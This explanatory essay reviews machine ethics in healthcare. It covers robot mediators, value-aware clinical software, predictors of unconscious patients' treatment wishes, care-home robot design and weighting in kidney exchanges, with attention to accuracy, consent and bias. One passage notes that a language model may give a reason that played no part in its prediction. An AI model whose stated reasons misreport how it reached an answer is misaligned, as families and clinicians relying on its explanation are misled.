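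The researchers filmed a humanoid robot intervening in simulated situations. They showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and asked whether the robot's responses were appropriate, according to the project's web page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Could Act as Ethical Mediators Between Patients and Caregivers* reports that the robot's wording became less accusatory after the feedback, with phrases such as "let's calm down". The researchers also planned to add physiological data so that the robot could detect emotions better. *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018) introduced a model that identifies what has gone wrong between the patient and caregiver and then selects an intervention.

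Physiological data makes sense for patients whose faces are hard to read, but a fast pulse doesn't distinguish anger from excitement. A caregiver may also raise her voice because the patient is hard of hearing. The viewers judged a video of other people arguing, so their answers don't show whether a couple would tolerate such a robot at home. If the robot interrupted the caregiver more often than the patient, she might think it had taken his side.

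### Comments on a treatment plan

Spain's national research council coordinates VALAWAI, a European research project on "value-aware" AI. The project's medical software is meant to comment on decisions before clinicians carry them out. According to the European Innovation Council's *VALAWAI*, the project also covers social media and social robots, and the EU's contribution is about €3.9 million.

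Hospital del Mar in Barcelona already has a system that helps patients and professionals decide together how intensive end-of-life treatment should be. VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols* describes a planned addition that would tell staff which values an action promotes or demotes, while leaving the choice to the doctor and patient. For instance, if a doctor considered moving a frail patient to intensive care, the tool might indicate that the move supports beneficence but conflicts with the patient's wish to stay on the ward.

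Someone first has to define the values precisely enough for a computer to apply them. In *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues describe early work on a collection of medical cases and plans to define the values formally. Researchers from the same institutions have since proposed an algorithm called the Bioethical Protocol Recommender, which learns what clinicians implicitly mean by each bioethical value and uses those meanings to design clinical protocols.

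MedEthEx takes the meaning of beneficence from ethicists, while the newer algorithm takes it from clinicians. The clinicians' version may suit their hospital better, but it may also reproduce their habits. If doctors on one ward routinely give very old patients less treatment, the algorithm could learn that beneficence requires less treatment at that age.

### What has changed since 2025

CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, VALAWAI's official report for October 2023 to March 2025, argues that training AI on carefully selected data isn't enough. It calls for systems that can reflect on their behaviour and justify it in moral terms. This is more ambitious than attaching value scores to a treatment plan, and a correct score wouldn't show that a system can do either.

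Other designers have moved away from scoring duties. The nine rules for the rehabilitation robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* state defaults and exceptions, so nobody has to assign points to a patient's privacy. Language models can take a case in ordinary words and answer at once. They are easier to consult than METHAD, but it is harder to find out which values produced their answers.

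Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* considers robots that help people with mild cognitive impairment stay independent at home. It proposes the Agent-Deed-Consequence model as an alternative to the principles of medical ethics. The model evaluates the agent's character or intentions, the act itself and its results. The proposal combines this model with deontic logic, a formal language for what is required, permitted or forbidden. A robot using it would still need a way to decide when a good result justifies a questionable act.

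### Objections to computing with the principles

Beauchamp and Childress don't rank their principles, so a program that chooses between actions has to add a ranking. MedEthEx's rule puts a fully autonomous refusal above the patient's life. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons acknowledge the problem and note that people tend to stress whichever duty serves their own interests. Following John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, they propose starting from firm judgements about particular cases, finding a principle that fits them, then testing it on more cases and revising it. On this view, the programmer discovers the ranking in ethicists' verdicts instead of inventing it. This defence is reasonable for a dilemma in which the verdicts are stable, but the ranking applies only to that dilemma, so a doctor can't use a rule about one patient refusing a drug to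 decide which of two patients should get a bed.

The scores can also hide the most important judgement. On the Internet2 slides, reminding a patient to take her medicine gets a score of −1 for "doing good to the patient". Looking for new tasks is the only action with a positive score, so the label evidently has a narrower meaning than it seems to.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, raise a related problem about autonomy. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to please its shareholders. If each of 10,000 shareholders gains one point, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh their gains. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough, but the wrong done to the manager shouldn't depend on how many people profit from it.

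Numerical scores can at least let others dispute a judgement, while a nurse's intuition leaves no record. But somebody has to look at the scores and know which ones matter. In the antibiotic case, raising the autonomy score for accepting the refusal from +1 to +2 reverses the recommendation, but halving all the harm and benefit scores does not change it. A program could run this check on every case. Here it would show the clinician that the recommendation depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous, which she could then discuss with the patient.

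Hooker and Kim also doubt that ethicists' intuitions are reliable enough to train a machine. They concede in a footnote that the review they cite mostly concerns whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs, so it is indirect evidence. A more practical worry is that the answers may depend on which ethicists supply them. Buchanan and Brock are American philosophers, and experts in a country where families usually make serious medical decisions together might not treat a daughter's objection as outside pressure on her mother.

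Anderson and colleagues answer that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. The survey about Annie, the patient who won't take her medicine, only partly supports this, because respondents agreed on rejecting restraint but often disagreed about milder measures. Robohub, which also put Annie's case to its readers, argued that designers should ask potential users what they expect instead of relying on academics, engineers and lawmakers.

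Agreement is easiest to find in simple cases, where clinicians least need a machine. A robot that counted only pleasure and pain could also decide not to report a patient who skips a medicine of slight benefit, so getting this case right is weak evidence that autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence are the right basis for deciding harder ones.

Anderson and Anderson respond that machines shouldn't make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim object that not choosing is also a choice. A robot whose patient has just refused a third dose will either report her or not. Its designers still make a moral choice if they tell it to call a nurse whenever the rule gives no clear answer, which puts a person in charge but takes away some of the patient's privacy.

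METHAD partly avoids the objection because its training cases were hard enough to reach ethics committees. But committees usually hear cases because competent people disagree about them, so a committee's conclusion may be only one of several defensible ones. A program trained on these cases therefore learns from answers that experts might reasonably reject, which are less reliable than the answers to easy cases.

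Even a single principle can be difficult to program. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) describes non-maleficence as a basic element of ethics for healthcare robots, but identifies several challenges in implementing it. An injection hurts, for example, so a robot that avoided every harm couldn't give one. It would need to identify which harms treatment justifies, which also involves beneficence and the patient's consent.

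Hooker and Kim propose replacing the scores with tests of an agent's reasons. They treat every action as a plan of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". A plan is acceptable only if its reasons would still make sense when everyone with the same reasons followed it. Lying whenever it is convenient fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe anyone and the lies would stop working. A plan violates somebody's autonomy if it interferes with that person's own plan. If a man plans to cross the road once no cars are coming, but steps out because he hasn't noticed one, pulling him back doesn't violate his autonomy, because his plan didn't include stepping in front of a car.

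The same reasoning suggests a different design for the reminder robot. A patient may intend to skip her tablet unless skipping it becomes dangerous. If so, reporting the danger wouldn't interfere with her plan. The robot can't detect an intention she has never expressed, but a nurse setting it up could ask her whether it may contact the doctor, and under what conditions. Hooker and Kim hold that interference doesn't violate a person's autonomy if she has given informed consent to it. Asking the patient would also give her a say in what Nao's five inputs leave to the doctor.

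Researchers could begin a test of METHAD or its successors by measuring how much ethicists disagree. Committees from several countries would judge the same difficult cases independently, and researchers would compare the program's judgments with those of every committee. If the committees agreed with one another in 70% of cases but the program agreed with one of them in 95%, it would have learned that committee's outlook rather than a standard shared by the profession.

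## Software that predicts what an unconscious patient would choose

When a patient is unconscious, someone else has to decide on her treatment, usually a relative acting as her surrogate. Ethicists have proposed software that would help by predicting which treatment she would choose. The software has no robot body, and the evidence about it comes from asking conscious people hypothetical questions.

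*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of S, a married woman of 26 who has severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive, a document stating which treatments she would want if she couldn't decide. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

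In many countries, surrogates are supposed to follow a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she had the capacity, and the claim is that her surrogate should make the same decision.

The argument for the claim starts from the fact that, before her injury, S could have refused tube feeding for reasons nobody else shared. Losing consciousness is no reason to start applying other people's values to her body. The main alternative is to do what is best for her, but whether feeding is best for S depends on how valuable it is to stay alive without awareness, and people disagree about that as deeply as her family does.

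### How often surrogates are right

Substituted judgement works only if surrogates know what patients would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that tested this. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing yes or no.

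More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to keep the patient alive. In one, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. According to *I Wish I Knew*, which concerns older couples, such discussions only seem to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know, so surrogates may feel surer without being right more often.

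The 68% score for surrogates measures how often they matched people's answers about an imagined future, since nobody can observe what an unconscious patient wants. Those answers also change. Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, puts the reliability of preferences about future treatment at 60% to 80%. If a woman gives the same answer only 80% of the time, a surrogate who knew her first answer would match her second only 80% of the time. Surrogates may therefore be closer to the best achievable score than 68% suggests, and no test of this kind could show that software is almost always right.

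### Predicting from the choices of similar people

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), the same three researchers then asked whether relatives predict patients' choices better than a simple rule. The rule assumes that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The researchers based it on surveys of the American public, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

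The rule matched patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates matched them in 78.4% of the same cases. Both scores are above 68%, probably because the scenarios suitable for this comparison were easier. Many scenarios gave no exact prognosis, so the researchers had to decide whether the wording sounded hopeful. Still, relatives who had known the patient for years did no better on average than a rule that made the same prediction for every patient in a scenario.

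In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) planned a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. A representative sample of the public would answer 110 to 130 questions. About 83 would cover the respondents' own characteristics and views, including their age, education, religion, health and attitudes to death. Others would cover general goals, such as whether they would accept a shorter life to avoid pain. The treatment questions would specify the patient's mental impairment, the burden of treatment, and the likely outcome, with its probability and duration.

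A statistical model would then link people's characteristics to their choices. For example, a doctor might enter the details of a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of recovering her ability to reason, and the model would estimate which treatment she would most likely prefer. The doctor and surrogate would consult it when they didn't know what she would want and it was also unclear which treatment was medically best.

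### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues' personalised predictor would use a language model that developers fine-tune, or train further, on texts by or about one patient. These could include emails, social media posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. Patients could also answer questions about treatment in advance, and relatives could answer them after the patient lost capacity. Developers could give medical records more influence than shopping history by training the model on the records more times.

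| | Patient preference predictor | Personalised predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Main input | The patient's characteristics and prognosis, compared with other people's survey answers | The patient's own writings, records and answers |
| Output | The treatment that similar people would most likely want | The patient's likely choice, how certain and strong her preference is, and how she would want the decision made |
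| When people see it | During discussions between doctor and surrogate, if her wishes and the best treatment are both unclear | When the surrogate chooses to consult it, or as the patient arranged beforehand |

The third item in the personalised output matters because some patients care who makes the decision as well as what it is. S might have wanted her husband to have the final say even if he chose something she wouldn't have.

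### When the two predictions disagree

Earp and colleagues imagine a case in which most women like S would refuse tube feeding, but the personalised predictor indicates that she would want it. The personalised prediction is specific to S, but whether it makes sense to follow it for that reason depends on how accurate it is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 women like S would refuse the feeding and 20 would want it, and that the personalised predictor is right for 80% of women in each group. The software would predict a wish for feeding for 16 of the 20 women who want it and 16 of the 80 who don't, so only half of those predictions would be right.

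At 90% accuracy, the prediction that S wants feeding would be right 69% of the time. At 70% accuracy, it would be right only 37% of the time. The calculation would be different if developers had started from a model already trained on population data, an option Earp and colleagues suggest. The personal prediction would then already reflect other women's choices, so the family shouldn't count them twice.

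The family could also examine what the prediction is based on. Perhaps S once messaged a friend, after seeing a film about a man who woke from a coma, that she would want to be kept alive while there was any hope. Her husband might reply that the doctors see no hope, and her parents might reply that she believed in miracles. The message gives them something she wrote to discuss, though it doesn't settle the dispute.

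### Accuracy tests in 2025 and 2026

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built what they describe as the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third added personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the highest average accuracy was 70.6%.

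How useful that accuracy is depends on how evenly people were split on CPR. If 65% wanted it, software that always predicted yes would be right 65% of the time. CPR is also a familiar treatment, so a model that predicts views about it may do worse on tube feeding.

The language-model version is at an earlier stage. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody on their team has completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They take encouragement from research at Stanford and Google DeepMind, which used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 people's answers to a general social survey. The simulations matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

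The simulation's 85% accuracy isn't directly comparable with the surrogates' 68% in the 2006 review, although Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve. The 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a simulation with a score of 85% would match 68% of them, the same as the surrogates. The social survey also wasn't about medical treatment.

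No published trial appears to have tested either kind of predictor with patients who had lost capacity. Such a trial could show whether families make different decisions, how distressed they are afterwards, and what patients who recover think of the choice, though it couldn't check most predictions directly.

### An AI agent that speaks for its user

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2026), Sim, Quek and colleagues let people train an AI agent to represent them. The researchers recruited 15 participants in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, through posters aimed at people with personal or family experience of life-limiting illness. Six participants couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

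Participants first told the agent, called ACPAgent, which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to a patient with weeks to live whose relatives disagree. In each, they decided whether they would want CPR, then saw the agent's recommendation and reasons. They could then correct the agent and change their stated preferences. The agent used the language model GPT-4o, and the researchers simulated training by adding each person's latest answers to its next instructions.

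Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). In nine of those, they had first chosen the opposite and accepted the agent's recommendation after reading its reasons, so the agent matched their original choice in 56 cases (about 75%). The lower figure is the relevant one for a proxy, because an unconscious patient can't read the software's reasons and change their mind.

Even the 75% accuracy may have little to do with personalisation. A count of the published decisions shows that the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, only three fewer than the agent. This comparison slightly favours the common answer, which was derived from the same choices it is tested on. But with so few people, the study can't show that the agent's accuracy came from personalisation.

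Sim and colleagues grouped participants' ideas for the agent into four roles:

- **Helping a person decide.** It would ask questions and describe likely outcomes. One woman wanted to know how much she would suffer before she answered.
- **Teaching.** People could rehearse difficult situations or use it to start a conversation with ageing parents.
- **Acting as a legal proxy.** It would defend a patient's recorded wishes if her relatives objected. One participant preferred this to relatives who would keep her alive whatever happened.
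- **Acting as a proxy with human approval.** It would argue for the patient's wishes, but a doctor or relative would take responsibility for the decision.

Participants often moved between these roles during the discussions, and the study doesn't establish how many would accept each one. Some had personal reasons for wanting an advocate. One man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but he panicked in her last hours and told the doctor something else. Another participant chose CPR in most scenarios, though she knew it often fails, because she wanted her children to feel that somebody had tried. Software based only on her own comfort and survival would leave out that reason.

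### Why a correct prediction isn't consent

Even if software correctly predicts that an unconscious patient would accept tube feeding, she hasn't agreed to it. By consenting, a patient gives doctors permission they didn't have before, and she can refuse for any reason. A surgeon who correctly guesses that a conscious patient would accept an operation still has to ask her.

This objection applies equally to relatives, because a husband's correct guess isn't his wife's consent either. His guess and the software's prediction are both evidence about what she would have chosen. The husband may also have legal authority to decide. Greater accuracy wouldn't give the software that authority.

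Patients can consent in advance to the use of a predictor. Earp and colleagues propose asking people, while they have capacity, whether they want one, which data it may use and how much weight it should have against their relatives' views. Their 2026 article also discusses other ethicists' suggestion that the software could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve. The approved directive would be the patient's own statement rather than a prediction. The title of another 2026 article, *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, suggests a similar priority.

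It is also unclear what the software should predict. Earp and colleagues want it to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear would have led her to choose something else. In their example, a patient's morbid fear of needles prevented her from consenting to intravenous drugs. Their predictor could support giving her the drugs anyway. Someone has to decide which fears to discount, the same judgement that MedEthEx leaves to the health worker. Accuracy tests can't easily check that judgement, because they compare predictions with what people say they want.

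### Statistics and the patient's own reasons

*Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) applies a problem from the philosophy of law to the group-based predictor. If 95% of the people in a stadium got in without paying, that is a poor reason to convict any one spectator without other evidence. Similarly, a patient's age and education may correlate with refusing tube feeding without being reasons for her to refuse it.

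The personalised predictor partly addresses this by using what she wrote. Earp and colleagues add that people accept a relative's report of what a patient wanted even if the relative doesn't understand why. That is reasonable when the relative heard it from the patient, but a prediction from her browsing history isn't based on anything she said about treatment.

A language model may give a reason that played no part in its prediction, as with the chatbot advice in Park and colleagues' experiment. Relatives could check whether an email it cites exists and concerns a similar situation, but developers would have to train the model without that email to find out whether it affected the prediction.

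*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a 2026 critique of personalised predictors, argues in part that software is hardly needed to predict the wishes of a patient who wrote clearly about life support, and has little relevant information about one who wrote only about football. Many people fall between these two cases, having said something about a relative's illness but nothing about their own. Personalised software is most likely to help with those patients, so researchers should report its accuracy for them separately.

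### Changed minds and unequal care

A patient's past preferences may no longer suit her. One participant in Sim and colleagues' study said cost might worry her at some stages of life but not others. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude old posts that no longer reflect their views, but people can also change after their last message. A man who once dreaded dementia may develop it and seem to enjoy his days, which is a reason to doubt that his earlier wish to refuse antibiotics should still bind him. Earp and colleagues accept that doctors should ask such a patient what he wants now, as far as he can express it. The objection is weaker for S, who as far as anyone can tell has no current wishes that conflict with her earlier ones.

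Records can also mislead because they show what patients did with the care they could get. A woman who repeatedly left hospital early because she couldn't afford to stay may appear to dislike treatment. Software that learned from her records could predict that she would refuse intensive care, even if somebody else would pay. The group predictor has a similar problem, since Rid and Wendler's survey would record race, income and health insurance. If uninsured people refuse treatment because they fear the bill, the model could wrongly predict refusal for an uninsured patient who would accept free care.

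Leaving out income and insurance wouldn't solve this, because other details, such as where a patient lives, can reveal much the same information. Survey designers could instead ask what people would choose if treatment cost them and their families nothing. They could also test accuracy separately for poorer patients and minorities, because high average accuracy can hide frequent mistakes about a small group. Relatives and doctors have prejudices too, but a model could repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

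### Families who defer to the prediction

A family that doesn't know what to do may treat the software's percentage as the answer. Critics cited by Earp and colleagues worry that relatives will find a direct answer hard to resist, and that those who disagree with it will feel they have to prove it wrong. Language models can also give confident-sounding answers based on little evidence. Earp and colleagues reply that using the predictor should be voluntary, that families should get counselling about its limits, and that it should show how uncertain its predictions are. They also think that disagreeing with a prediction could help relatives notice when they are following their own wishes instead of the patient's.

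Making the software voluntary doesn't help much once relatives have seen the prediction, because they can't forget it. If S's husband wants to consult it and her parents don't, someone also has to settle that dispute first. A doctor could reduce the pressure by asking each relative to write down what S would want, and why, before anyone sees the result.

Surrogates may welcome the chance to defer somewhat to a prediction, since they often find these decisions distressing. It could relieve a daughter of the feeling that her father's death was her choice alone. But surrogates also seem to want to keep control. The subtitle of Howard, Rivlin and colleagues' *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) gives their view as "Good Idea, but I Should Decide How They Are Used". Patients may care less about leaving surrogates in control. Earp and colleagues cite research in which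 only 21.8% of patients still prioritized family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

### Accuracy, authorship and trust

Trust in these predictors should depend on how accurate they are and whether the patient authored them. Accuracy determines how much weight a prediction deserves as evidence. A family should want to know how often the software is right about similar patients facing the same decision, and whether it is right more often than always guessing the most common choice.

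Whether the software's answers can count as the patient's own depends on her part in creating it. If S had trained it, checked its answers and asked her doctors to follow it, they would have a reason to do so even if her husband objected, much as they would with an advance directive. But she would have given that permission because she believed the software could predict her wishes. If tests later showed that its predictions were often wrong for people like her, her permission would be a weak reason to follow it.

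One participant in Sim and colleagues' study trusted the agent because she had trained it, but said her confidence would depend on how often, how thoroughly and how recently she had tested it. S never trained or tested an agent. A prediction from her old messages could inform the discussion between her husband and parents, but it would not give either side the right to overrule the other.

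## Collecting values from the people affected: care-home robots and kidney allocation

A robot shared by a whole nursing home, or software that chooses which of two patients gets a kidney, affects people who want different things. Researchers have therefore tried to design both around the values of a group, rather than asking what one patient would have wanted, as a family can when a patient is unconscious. For the robot, they interviewed residents, relatives and staff, and for the kidney software, they asked members of the public to choose between pairs of patients.

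### A robot that walks residents to therapy

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) studied plans for a robot in a Swiss nursing home. The robot would find a resident, remind her of her therapy appointment, walk with her, keep her company on the way and hand her over to the therapist. It was meant to get residents to therapy on time and save staff some work.

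The researchers recruited 23 people. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, they asked what mattered to the person in each of the robot's six tasks. They then laid out 14 cards, each naming and defining a value, and asked the person to pick the three most important. They also held two group discussions. In one, residents watched a real robot demonstrate possible behaviors.

Every card had at least one supporter, and the answers added eight more values, including collaboration, efficiency and individuality (attention to each person's needs and preferences). Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Zhong and Schmiedel don't give separate counts for each group, but the groups clearly had different concerns.

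| Group | People | What members of the group wanted from the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 5 | To keep what they tell it private, respect their rooms, and let them choose which of its services to use |
| Caregivers | 8 | To put safety first, and tell staff when a resident is unwell |
| Therapists | 5 | To support a dizzy resident physically, and tell them when somebody refuses therapy |
| Relatives | 3 | To reassure the resident, show polite authority, and avoid talking about the family |
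| Bystanders at an information session | 2 | To have some humour, and learn about residents by talking to them instead of from files |

How often people mentioned a value is a poor guide to its priority. Autonomy ranked low by number of mentions, yet every group agreed that a resident may refuse therapy. All the groups except the residents wanted the robot to encourage her first. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that people mentioned autonomy less because it mostly came up when a resident refused, whereas safety mattered throughout the journey. A designer who used the counts as weights would therefore build a robot that overruled residents too readily.

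The groups did disagree about letting residents walk back alone after therapy. Some residents wanted to, but a caregiver objected that some can't judge the danger and that staff then have to search for them. Zhong and Schmiedel would let the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and notify staff. This is reasonable for a resident who understands the risk, but if a resident gets lost, notifying staff helps only if someone is free to go after her.

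### Competence, responsibility and discretion

Participants often mentioned trust together with competence and responsibility. On the cards, competence meant being able to meet other people's needs, and responsibility meant an obligation to do what is necessary and prevent harm. Zhong and Schmiedel conclude that people will trust the robot only if it shows both. For example, a robot needs competence to bring the right resident to the right room, and responsibility to stop and call a caregiver if she feels faint.

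People linked trust to competence partly because the card for trust defined it as a firm belief that a person or thing is reliable. This definition is close to capacity trust, so people who chose the card had good reason to talk about whether the robot would work. The interviews also can't show that making a robot more competent would raise trust in it.

Some residents meant more by trust than reliability. One wanted to be able to trust the robot's decisions, which Zhong and Schmiedel interpret as an expectation that it would act in residents' interests. Another chose the trust card because they were convinced that anything said to the robot would stay confidential. Caregivers and therapists, however, associated trust with being informed promptly and being able to step in. Reports from the robot to staff could therefore increase the staff's trust in it while reducing the residents' trust.

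### What the robot should tell the staff

Caregivers and therapists wanted the robot to carry a report on the resident's condition at each handover. Caregivers generally agreed that conversations with the robot should be confidential, except for information about physical and psychological conditions. This exception could cover almost anything personal, such as a resident saying that she slept badly because she misses her husband.

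The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe developed a method for such choices called care-centred value-sensitive design. In Zhong and Schmiedel's summary, designers examine the setting, the care practice, the people involved, the type of robot, and how the practice expresses four values. Attentiveness, responsibility and competence are values of the caregiver, while reciprocity concerns the two-way relationship between the caregiver and the person receiving care. Van Wynsberghe adapted these values from Joan Tronto's ethics of care, a theory that starts from relationships in which people depend on one another.

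The practice in this nursing home is walking residents to therapy. A caregiver who walks with a resident can notice that she is limping, decide whether the therapist needs to know, and steady her if she stumbles. The resident can also ask the caregiver not to tell anyone about something. If a robot takes over the walk, staff lose the chance to notice problems like a limp, which helps explain why they want reports from the robot. The reports would restore some of the attentiveness, but the walk would lose its reciprocity unless the resident could also tell the robot not to report something.

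The method identifies this requirement but doesn't settle how much the staff should learn. Zhong and Schmiedel propose that a robot that notices a resident is unwell should ask her permission before telling caregivers. It would report a refusal of therapy with or without her permission. Zhong and Schmiedel don't say who could change these settings. The table gives one possible design for the whole choice.

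| What happens on the walk | What the robot records | Whom it tells | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses therapy | The refusal, without her reason | The therapist and the caregiver on duty | The home, after consulting residents |
| She falls or stops responding | The time, the place and what it detected | The nearest caregiver, immediately | Nobody on the ward |
| She says that her knee hurts | Nothing unless she agrees | The therapist, if she agrees | The resident |
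| She talks about a quarrel with her son | Nothing | Nobody | The resident, if she wants to send a message |

The third row depends on whether the resident is free to say no. She may feel unable to refuse a robot that asks her in a corridor with the therapist waiting, and a resident with dementia may agree without understanding the question. A nurse could discuss the settings with her beforehand and again every few months. The last column matters because a busy caregiver might otherwise switch on full reports for everybody, and residents would keep confiding in a robot that now reported what they told it.

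The quarrel also involves the son, who hasn't agreed to anything. All the relatives in the study disliked the idea of giving the robot information about the family. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot change the subject when a conversation reaches sensitive family matters. But a lonely resident may want to talk about her son more than anything else. A robot that listened without storing what she said would protect his privacy while still letting her talk about him.

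Recording less can ease other conflicts too. Zhong and Schmiedel describe research by Kim's team on a camera that detects falls in an older person's bathroom. When the person asked the camera to stop filming, medical staff were concerned for the person's dignity, while caregivers thought they needed to keep watching. The findings led to software that analyses the movement of a person's joints instead of storing the camera's images. Staff could still learn about a fall, though some people would object to any camera in the bathroom.

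### Turning public choices into weights

The interviews revealed people's reasons but didn't measure how much weight one value should have against another. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to get such weights from the public. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. There are too many possible combinations for people to search, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use software. Committees often set the weights that favour one match over another.

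The researchers first asked 100 online participants to name four attributes that a policy on allocating kidneys morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. They kept the three that most people wanted to count: age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These details make eight profiles, and each person judged all 28 possible pairs, which produced 8,092 choices.

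A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the choices into a score, p, for each profile. The scores predict how likely a randomly chosen participant is to prefer patient i to patient j:

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Only the ratio between scores matters, so the researchers gave the most popular profile (a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank) a score of 1. Now take two other 30-year-olds. The first rarely drank but has skin cancer in remission, and that profile scores 0.236. The second drank heavily but has no other health problem, and scores 0.103. The prediction is:

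0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103) = 0.70

About 70% of participants would therefore give the kidney to the first patient.

Suppose both patients have blood type B and donors with type A. The only other pair in the exchange is a patient with type A whose donor has type B. Either 30-year-old can swap with that pair, but not both. The software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, which is two. It then picks the two-transplant solution whose patients have the highest total score. Here it chooses the first 30-year-old, and the heavy drinker keeps waiting.

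The software never reduces the number of transplants to help a patient with a higher score. Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties because they had only asked people to choose between single patients, and not whether one higher-scoring patient should count for more than two lower-scoring ones.

The researchers tested the method in 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. The exchange found matches for about 62% of the pairs with or without the weights. Patients' chances were roughly the same across profiles without the weights, but adding them made the exchange match patients with the most popular profile nearly twice as often as those with the least popular one. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match by blood type, in which the patient has type O or the donor has type AB.

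When the researchers replaced the exact scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, the results hardly changed. In a tie between two patients, a preference held by 51% of the public can therefore have the same effect as one held by 94%.

### People who change their answers

Freedman and colleagues asked each person about each pair once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated some kidney dilemmas in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which the information appeared. In the larger of their two experiments, they analysed answers from 52 people. Participants almost always repeated their answers when nearly everybody favoured the same patient, but on three controversial pairs they departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 were consistent on every repeated pair.

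People took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. They changed their answers most often when their other choices implied that the two patients deserved nearly equal priority.

A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. The 404 people it analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers to repeated dilemmas about 6% to 20% of the time. Some came to consider fewer features of the patients, while others varied with no clear pattern. Software trained on participants' choices was less accurate at predicting the choices of people whose answers and apparent priorities were unstable.

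People can change their minds within a single conversation. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants, when asked for their reasons, reversed their view of whether a patient's dependents should matter.

Random changes do less damage to a public ranking than to a profile of one person. Suppose that 70% of people really prefer the first 30-year-old, and that everyone gives the opposite answer 15% of the time. The expected result of the survey is:

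0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.64

The first patient still wins. If the true split is 52% to 48%, the expected result is 51.4%, and chance could easily reverse the order in a sample of 289 people. One patient would then lose every such tie because of who happened to answer the survey.

Changes that come from reflection don't cancel out as more people take part. If most people stop penalising heavy drinkers once they have thought about it, a survey of first answers will rank patients in the wrong order. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or something else. A later answer deserves more weight if the person can explain what changed her mind. If her answer changed only because she had stopped reading half of the details by the fifth session, the earlier one is probably better.

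### Copying reasons as well as choices

Several of these researchers have since argued that learning from choices isn't enough. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that many people want a system that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that reports its reasoning truthfully. They think some people will trust no other kind of system to act for them when the stakes are high, though they don't claim that it is always best.

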